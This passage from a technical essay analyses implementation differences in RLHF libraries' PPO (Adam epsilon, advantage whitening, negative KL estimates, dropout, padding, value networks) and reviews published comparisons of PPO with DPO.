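| Approximate KL | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
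| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The KL in this table is half the mean squared change in the tokens' log probabilities. It measures how far the updates moved the policy from the one that generated the responses, not its distance from the reference model. With PyTorch's Adam, this KL was six times as large. The copy of TensorFlow's Adam nearly reproduces OpenAI's numbers on the same data, so the optimizer must account for almost all of the gap.

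In full training runs, the choice of Adam implementation made little difference with the smallest GPT-2 but mattered more with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With PyTorch's Adam, the larger model's KL divergence from the reference model spiked early and reached 17.5 in one sentiment run, against a target of 6. One possible reason is that individual parameters in a larger model have smaller gradients, so more of them would fall in the range where Adam's ε matters.

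PyTorch's Adam does not necessarily ruin RLHF. Huang and colleagues list AdamW, a close relative, with an ε of 10⁻⁵ for their TL;DR runs and do not mention the TensorFlow variant. Their larger models did well, though the team also used a learning rate less than a quarter of the one OpenAI had used for style tasks.

### One text per update

Early TRL updated the model after every text, so it made 1,024 updates per batch of 256 texts, where OpenAI's method would have made 4. Adam increases the effect of this difference because it rescales gradients, so an update based on one text can move a parameter about as far as an update based on 256.

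TRL would move a parameter 256 times as far per batch as OpenAI's code if all the updates pointed the same way, and 16 times as far if they pointed in random directions, because the distance would then grow with the square root of the number of updates. The two versions of Adam differ most in the first thousand updates, which TRL completes within its first batch. OpenAI's style runs took about 250 batches to complete that many.

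Updating after each text also changes how whitening affects the advantages. OpenAI's code whitens them by subtracting the mean advantage of a minibatch (the texts used in one update) and dividing by the standard deviation. In Huang, Liu and von Werra's reproduction, the minibatch is the whole batch, so a text that turned out better than the others mostly keeps positive advantages.

Von Werra told a user in 2020 that TRL whitens advantages too. In version 0.4.1, the loss function has to compute the advantages from the rewards of one minibatch, which is one text by default, so it apparently subtracts the mean over that text's tokens alone.

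Suppose a four-token text earns 2 points more than the value function predicted, and the whole surprise comes at the last token. With λ at 0.95, whitening within the text has this effect:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 1.71 | 1.81 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| After whitening | −1.32 | −0.47 | 0.42 | 1.36 |

The text scored 2 points better than predicted, but the update makes its first two tokens less likely. If it had scored 2 points worse than predicted, every sign would be reversed and those tokens would become more likely. The update still moves later tokens in the right direction, which may help explain why the film-review run worked. Beating the prediction by only 0.1 points would give the same whitened advantages, so the update doesn't depend on how much better than predicted the text was.

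PyTorch's variance function causes a smaller discrepancy because it divides by n − 1 by default, while OpenAI's TensorFlow code divides by n. The difference is negligible over thousands of tokens, but over four tokens it raises the standard deviation by 15%, and for a single token PyTorch's result is undefined.

According to Hugging Face's documentation, by version 0.11.0 TRL's loss function takes advantages that have already been computed, and the default minibatch is 128 texts. Hugging Face does not compare the old and new behavior.

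### Whitened rewards and running averages

OpenAI's 2019 code whitens the token rewards but adds the mean back. The formula is (r − mean) / sd + mean, where sd is the standard deviation of the token rewards in a minibatch. These rewards already include the KL penalty, so the score and the penalty keep their relative weight.

Adding the mean back has a side effect when texts vary in length. Suppose every summary in a batch has 30 tokens, with a reward of 3 at the last token and 0 at the others. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.54. Whitening turns the 3 into about 5.5 and each 0 into −0.086. Each extra token therefore lowers the total reward by 0.086, which favors shorter summaries. If the average reward were negative, extra tokens would usually raise the total instead.

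This could explain why whitening shortened the summaries in Huang and colleagues' TL;DR test, though they don't discuss the mechanism. The side effect was harmless in OpenAI's 2019 style tasks because the code always sampled 24 tokens.

trlX divides the reward model's scores by a running estimate of their standard deviation. A summary's reward then depends less on which others happen to share its batch. But dividing only the scores makes the KL penalty stronger relative to them whenever the standard deviation is above 1. On validation data, the scores of Huang and colleagues' 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B reward models had standard deviations of about 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9. Dividing by these would make a β of 0.05 act like 0.08, 0.07 and 0.10.

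If trlX's scores had a similar spread, the scaling would make its β of 0.005 on TL;DR act like 0.01 at most. That is still only a fifth of OpenAI's β, so the scaling would not make up for the weak penalty. The trlX team reported that the scaling improved performance but gave no figures.

TRL 0.11.0 has options for scaling, centering and clipping the scores and for whitening the rewards. All are off by default, so a default run uses the reward function's own scale.

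### How a KL estimate turns negative

KL divergence can't be negative, but TRL users have reported values far below zero. These values result from how the code estimates the divergence. The standard method, described in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* from the online textbook RLHF Book, is to sample texts from the policy and average the log ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's. A single text can give a negative value, and so can a small batch when the two models are almost identical, but the average over many samples can't stay below zero.

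That guarantee disappears if the texts come from a different distribution. A minimum length is a simple example, because the generator refuses to pick the EOS token until the text is long enough. Suppose the two models assign these probabilities at some position:

| Next token | Reference model | Policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOS | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| good | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
| bad | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |

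The true KL is 0.8 · 1.39 − 0.2 · 1.39 = 0.83. But the generator never picks EOS here, so every sample has a log ratio of −1.39 and the estimate is −1.39. With β at 0.2, the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.28 points per token. Ten such tokens add 2.8 points, more than the rerun's film-review classifier gives an extremely positive sentence. The policy gets this bonus without changing its writing, since both models choose "good" and "bad" equally often when EOS is excluded.

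Top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens, creates a similar loophole. Suppose k is 2 and the reference model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A policy that gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.21 has a true KL of 0.14. But the generator samples only the first two tokens, and the policy has made both less likely, so the KL estimate is −0.30. The sampling cutoffs in trlX's film-review example and in RL4LMs carry the same risk.

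OpenAI's 2019 code avoided both problems. It sampled from the whole vocabulary and always generated the same number of tokens.

By October 2020, von Werra had run into negative KL twice and wrote his own sampling function to get around it. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* now recommends that TRL users generate text with ordinary random sampling, no minimum length and no top-k or top-p cutoff. It also advises them to keep KL between 0 and 10. However, its explanation of the minimum-length problem is backwards, because it describes a policy that gives EOS a very low probability and the other tokens high ones, which would make the KL estimate positive.

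In the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a user quoted another version of the FAQ. The user had the correct direction but still couldn't see why the settings mattered. That version also warns about padding. When one text in a batch ends before the others, the generator fills the gap with padding tokens. If the code includes these tokens in the KL estimate, the policy can increase its reward by making them unlikely.

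This explanation alone cannot account for some extreme failures. In *Unstable PPO training*, a forum user reports a KL of −5,529.82 and an average probability ratio of about 2 × 10¹⁵, followed by a crash. A ratio that large suggests a numerical fault or two inconsistent probability calculations. The user had tried several remedies, including setting a minimum length, which Hugging Face advises against.

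Huang, Liu and von Werra suggest that PyTorch's larger Adam steps might contribute to negative KL. If the code samples texts from the policy and scores them with the same probabilities, the expected KL estimate stays at or above zero however far the policy moves. Larger steps therefore can't make the expected estimate negative by themselves, though they might make a policy exploit a mismatch between the sampling and scoring probabilities sooner.

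TRL 0.11.0 also lets users replace the estimate with the absolute value of the log ratio, a squared version, or the full KL over all possible next tokens. None of these can be negative. In the EOS example, the full KL would be 0.83 and would penalize the policy for this behavior. The default is still the simple log ratio, perhaps because the full KL requires storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position.

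### Dropout

PPO computes each token's probability at least twice, once when it samples the text and again during the update. The RLHF Book's *RL Implementation & Practice* recommends storing the first probability and recomputing the second at each step. Before any update, the ratio of the two should be exactly 1.

Dropout disables a different random part of the network on each forward pass, so the same policy can give the same token different log probabilities. If these differences were random with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 5% of the probability ratios would fall outside PPO's clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 before the policy had learned anything. The KL estimate would contain the same noise.

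OpenAI turned dropout off for policy training in 2019. Huang and colleagues also turned it off for SFT and reward modeling, for consistency. The RL4LMs team saw divergence with dropout on, which fits this explanation, but they published no curves comparing runs with and without dropout.

TRL's configuration pages for versions 0.4.1 and 0.11.0 list no dropout setting. Hugging Face's models load with dropout off, but PyTorch's training mode turns it on for any model whose configuration includes it. Whether a run used dropout therefore depends on the model and on whether the code switched it to training mode, which the user may never see.

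### Where a text ends

Continuations in OpenAI's 2019 style tasks had no natural end. The code sampled 24 tokens and ignored any EOS token. It then cut the text at the first period from the 16th token onward and replaced the rest with padding. A continuation without such a period got a score of −1, regardless of the reward model's output.

OpenAI padded sequences with a token outside GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2 has no padding token, so a common shortcut in Hugging Face's software is to pad with the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. TRL's documentation for version 0.11.0 and the trlX reward-model code in the December 2022 report on Weights & Biases both do this.

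Using EOS as the padding token can cause trouble in SFT. Training code usually ignores padding when it computes the loss, so the model isn't trained to end a text. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps writing after the summary should have ended. They used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to stop, but they give no figures for a model that pads with EOS. The problem hardly mattered in TRL's film-review run, because the program chose the length of each continuation.

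Using one token for both purposes can also shift the place where the code reads a reward. A common rule is to find the first padding token and go back one position. Huang and colleagues print these scores for the end of a summary:

| Token | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

With a separate padding token, the rule selects EOS and returns 0.65. If padding and EOS are the same token, the search stops at EOS, so the rule goes back one position to the question mark and returns 0.24. Either position can work if the reward model was trained on it, but the risk is that training and PPO use different positions.

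Two write-ups differ on where OpenAI's 2020 code reads the reward. In a 2023 post, Huang, Liu and von Werra wrote that the code reads it just before the EOS token, and the version of the post for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, repeats this. In a 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues wrote that the code reads it at the EOS token itself.

The 2024 account is more likely to be right. It describes code that keeps the EOS token and fills everything after it with padding, so "one before the padding" is the EOS token. The earlier account may misidentify the start of the padding as EOS. But neither write-up includes the lines of OpenAI's code that would show which is right.

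The 2023 post and the 2024 paper also differ on whether the 2020 code stops sampling at EOS. The post says that it does, while the paper suggests that it always samples 48 tokens and discards those after EOS. This matters less, because the remaining text has the same distribution either way. Sampling past EOS only adds computation, provided the discarded tokens are left out of the KL penalty and the loss.

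Whether the code adds padding on the left or the right makes little difference, as long as it leaves the padding out when numbering token positions. Generation needs padding on the left of the prompt, while reward-model training had it on the right. For the 6.9B reward model, Huang and colleagues found an average difference of 0.0005 points between the two.

### A value head or a separate network

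In OpenAI's 2019 code and in early TRL, the value function was an extra output of the policy network. OpenAI initially set that output's weights to zero, so it first predicted a reward of 0 at every token. From 2020, OpenAI used a separate value network that started as a copy of the reward model.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* separates the policy and value networks because early updates to a shared value function can damage the pretrained policy. Separate networks did better than shared ones in OpenAI's test, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from initializing the value network from the reward model.

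A reward model isn't a good starting point for a value function, because its scores before EOS are almost always negative. In Huang and colleagues' example, the score is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at EOS. The first score misses the final reward by 5.52 points, while a value head that predicts 0 would miss it by 0.65.

But the copied network already has features that distinguish good summaries from bad ones, and it can learn the correct level during PPO. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research by Noukhovitch and others for the claim that starting this way improves the first policy updates, but they did not test the alternative.

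### Which differences have controlled evidence

| Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Version of Adam | Same texts and rewards with each version, plus full runs with two model sizes |
| Reward whitening | TL;DR runs with and without it, with GPT-3.5 as judge |
| Shared or separate value network | OpenAI's direct comparison of reward |
| Scaling by a running standard deviation | The trlX team's statement, without figures |
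| Negative KL from generation settings | Arithmetic and users' reports |
| Dropout | A sound explanation and the RL4LMs team's report of divergence |
| EOS as padding | Huang and colleagues' warning, without figures |
| One text per update, position of the reward | No published comparison |

Only the first three rows rest on controlled comparisons, and none of those used TRL, trlX or RL4LMs. Of the three, only the whitening test measured a win rate, with a language model as the judge. The arithmetic proves that the negative-KL loophole exists, but users' reports aren't enough to determine how many failed runs it caused. When a run differs from a published curve, it therefore makes sense to compare generation settings and the optimizer's ε before blaming the learning rate or β.

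## The libraries' PPO as the baseline for DPO

Researchers soon began comparing new methods with the libraries' PPO. The best-known case is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a Stanford method that trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reported that DPO did better than PPO on both film reviews and TL;DR summaries.

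DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by e^(r/β). Solving that formula for r gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the reward model's loss, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy on the pairs directly:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

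Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of the chosen text by 3 and lowered that of the rejected text by 2. The implied rewards then differ by 0.5, so the policy predicts the human choice with 62% probability.

### Which code and which models

In their film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues ran two versions of PPO with the classifier's true score as the reward. They cite trlX 0.6.0 for the off-the-shelf version, but in their appendix they call it the "TRL" run and say it used TRL's settings. The prompts of 2 to 8 tokens also match von Werra's notebook. The citation for trlX lists von Werra first, which may explain the confusion, but it is unclear which library's code they ran. For the other version, they normalized the rewards, tuned the settings further and sampled 1,024 texts per step, four times TRL's early default.

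On TL;DR, both DPO and PPO started from CarperAI's GPT-J SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues don't name the PPO checkpoint, but they mention using their modifications for PPO with learned rewards, which suggests they trained the policy themselves instead of using CarperAI's.

They also tried a 6B dialogue model that its developers had trained with PPO in trlX. They found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it beat a 2.8B model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, so they left the 6B model out. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they generated 128 answers per question and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

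### Film reviews: reward against KL

The film-review policy was GPT-2-large after SFT on IMDB. It wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, which gave six pairs per prompt, or 150,000 in total. In each pair, the continuation with the higher classifier score was the preferred one. DPO trained on these pairs. PPO used the classifier's score as its reward in one setup and a reward model trained on the pairs in another.

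The team made 22 runs across all methods, with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO and β values from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. It measured the policy's average reward and its KL from the SFT model every 100 steps. DPO got the highest reward at every level of KL, even compared with PPO trained on the true reward. The results appear only in a chart, so the size of DPO's lead and the gap between the two PPO versions are hard to state precisely.

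DPO's lead must come from the PPO runs falling short of the best achievable reward. At any level of KL, the policy with the highest average reward is one that reweights the reference model by e^(r/β). PPO is optimizing toward this policy when it has the true reward. DPO was trained only on which of two texts scored higher, not by how much, so its target was slightly off. The chart doesn't show whether PPO's shortfall came from the algorithm, poor settings or faulty code. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, longer training had closed most of a similar gap.

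The KL targets may also have put PPO at a disadvantage. The lowest target was 3 nats, well above the roughly 0.7 needed to write only positive reviews. An adaptive penalty weakens while KL is below its target, so PPO's results at low KL probably come from policies still early in training, whereas some DPO runs had a strong penalty throughout.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) repeats the comparison with fixed penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.3. PPO again had access to the true reward, and DPO again performed better. However, this PPO code was based on trlX, so a problem in the library could still explain the result.

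### TL;DR: win rates by temperature

For TL;DR, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. DPO won about 61% of comparisons at temperature 0. PPO's win rate was also highest at 0, at 57%, and fell to about the level of the untuned GPT-J at high temperatures. DPO's win rate changed much less. Ramamurthy and colleagues had seen policies do badly when training and testing used different sampling methods. Such a mismatch might explain PPO's decline, but Rafailov and colleagues don't give the sampling settings they used in PPO training.

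The team also asked people to compare summaries from several models with those from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with a simple prompt and once with a prompt that also asked for concise summaries.

| Win rate against PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
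| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

PPO scores higher than DPO with the simple prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because GPT-4 otherwise rated long, repetitive summaries higher than people did. That choice is reasonable, and the human ratings support it. Of 272 responses, 58% favored DPO, which is more than chance would easily produce.

The same ratings suggest that this PPO model was not especially strong. People preferred it to the SFT model 57% of the time, while trlX's annotators had preferred the larger PPO models to SFT more than 70% of the time. But GPT-4 with the concise prompt chose PPO over SFT more often than people did, 68% of the time, which is about the same as the 2024 estimate for TRL's 1B run.

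DPO's lead was larger when the team tested the same policies on CNN/Daily Mail news articles without further training. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's beat them 26% of the time.

### What stronger PPO changed

A new method looks better than it is if its authors compare it with a poorly implemented old one. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested this objection by improving PPO before comparing it with DPO. They built on DeepSpeed-Chat, another open library, and made three changes:

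- They normalized advantages.
- They increased the batch from 64 responses to 512.
- They let the reference model slowly follow the policy, as a moving average of its parameters.

They added the changes one at a time. The dialogue column below gives the average score from a separate reward model. The other columns give the share of programming problems solved within 5 attempts (APPS, introductory level) or 1,000 attempts (CodeContest).

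| Training | Dialogue | APPS | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

On APPS, unmodified PPO more than halved the SFT model's success rate, so anyone using it as a baseline there would have drawn the wrong conclusion about PPO. On CodeContest, it solved fewer problems than SFT within 1,000 attempts, but more within 10 (4.3% against 0.9%) and within 100 (6.0% against 4.3%). Xu and colleagues say larger batches helped most, but in these columns normalizing advantages helped more. On dialogue, unmodified PPO already scored 0.706, compared with 0.611 for DPO, and the three changes together added only 0.012.

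Early TRL also normalized advantages, but apparently only within a single text, and trlX's film-review example used batches of 16. The retuned PPO in the DPO paper already had batches of 1,024, so small batches can't explain its result. A moving reference model might not have helped on film reviews, because it lets the policy drift further from the SFT model, and the chart plots that distance.

Xu and colleagues also explain how DPO can produce a policy that favors texts missing from the preference data. Suppose the reference model writes only texts A and B, half the time each, and the data contains one comparison, in which A won. A policy that writes A 10% of the time, B never, and an unseen text C 90% of the time has a perfect DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of A and B. PPO's KL penalty would rule out C. Real language models give almost every text some probability,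 so the example is extreme, but DPO does depend more than PPO on how well the preference pairs cover what the policy might write. In a safety experiment, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time, rising to 71.8% after extra SFT on safe answers from the preference data. PPO reached 99.5% without that step.

Xu and colleagues' evidence for PPO has its own weak baseline. On CodeContest, DPO solved no problems and wrote meaningless code. This may be a real limit of DPO, but such a complete failure could also come from poor settings. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO for 42 of 100 questions and DPO for 30, with 28 ties, a difference that could be due to chance. The team did not test IMDB or TL;DR, so they did not directly check either of the original results.

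### The same task in other hands

Other researchers have compared the methods on TL;DR. *Back to Basics* (2024) introduced RLOO to language models and used both PPO and DPO as baselines. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) proposes a method that combines the two. GPT-4 was the judge in all three rows:

| Comparison | Policy | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, wins over human summaries | GPT-J, 6B | 57% | 61% |
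| *Back to Basics*, wins over human summaries | Pythia, 6.9B | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| *DPO Meets PPO*, wins over SFT | Pythia, 2.8B | 41% | 58% |

In the last row, PPO lost to the SFT model it started from, so that run is weak evidence of what PPO can do. *MA-RLHF* (2024) reports that DPO did not beat PPO on TL;DR with a 2B model, but did on dialogue.

Results on dialogue vary even more. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with Llama 2 7B. *Back to Basics* used the original Llama 7B on data from the same source and reports win rates of 32.0% for PPO and 61.9% for DPO. Its PPO model's answers averaged about 16 tokens, compared with about 104 for its DPO model. The short PPO answers suggest that something went wrong in PPO training.

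*OpenRLHF* (2024) describes a later library with many PPO refinements built in. In the paper, PPO beat SFT 63.5% of the time and DPO beat SFT 60.1% of the time, but each figure has a standard error of 3.8 points, so these results don't distinguish the two methods.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still draw on the original result when they describe PPO. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) cites the DPO paper as evidence that PPO performs worse. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reuses the DPO paper's film-review setup, with the same policy model and classifier, to study how to choose pairs for DPO.

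Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, argues that earlier comparisons often confuse differences between algorithms with differences between implementations. Li put 51 algorithms into one code base with shared data handling and optimizer settings. With a 1.5B model, a variant of GRPO solved 58.0% of grade-school mathematics problems and DPO 49.1%, each averaged over three seeds. On harder mathematics, the best and worst of five methods were only 0.54 points apart. This is a well-controlled comparison of reinforcement learning with DPO, but it doesn't test PPO, which has a value function that GRPO lacks. Li didn't run reinforcement learning at 3B or 7B, and the ranking of the other methods reversed at 7B. Even the shared code at first had a bug that made supposedly different seeds give identical results.

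Recent theory explains why neither RLHF nor DPO should always win. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) assumes perfect optimization and shows that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent people's true preferences but the policy can't represent the best behavior. If only the reward model is limited, DPO can do better. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods have the same best policy only under a certain condition and otherwise optimize different objectives. Neither result explains why PPO lost to DPO on film reviews, where PPO had the true reward and the theory gives DPO no advantage, which suggests that the problem was PPO's optimization.

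### Whether tuning effort should count

A defender of DPO can answer that most users don't have an expert to tune PPO, so results at realistic effort matter too. Rafailov and colleagues say they hardly tuned DPO, though they did use a β of 0.5 on TL;DR instead of their usual 0.1. They tuned PPO beyond the library's settings and gave it the true reward on film reviews, and it still lost to DPO. Using the true reward removes any error from a learned reward model, but it doesn't fix a bad KL estimate, a badly scaled advantage or a poor learning rate.

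Later experience supports the point about effort. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) sums up earlier work by saying that PPO usually does better in leading production models but takes more skill to tune. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which trained a language model for statistics, tried GRPO first, found it highly sensitive to its settings, and got better results after switching to DPO. Even Huang and colleagues, who studied PPO's details more closely than most, had two 1B runs fail.

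The film-review result therefore gave someone choosing a tool in 2023 useful evidence that PPO with TRL's settings traded KL for reward poorly, and that moderate retuning did not fix this. It is much weaker evidence about PPO as an algorithm, because the experiment tested only a few implementations and settings.

Results with trlX itself were also mixed. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) used the library for dialogue models, and PPO improved more than DPO as the models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. It also repeated the DPO paper's test on unfamiliar news articles, where PPO won 8.5% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and DPO won 6.0%. This is the opposite order from the DPO paper, though both win rates are very low.

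*Back to Basics* compares PPO with RLOO, another reinforcement learning method, which keeps the sampling and the reward model but drops the value function. RLOO beat human-written TL;DR summaries 77.9% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than PPO with the same reward model and 11 points more often than DPO. It also beat DPO on dialogue with both base models. In those experiments, PPO's weak results came from its specific components or how the team set it up, not from reinforcement learning itself.
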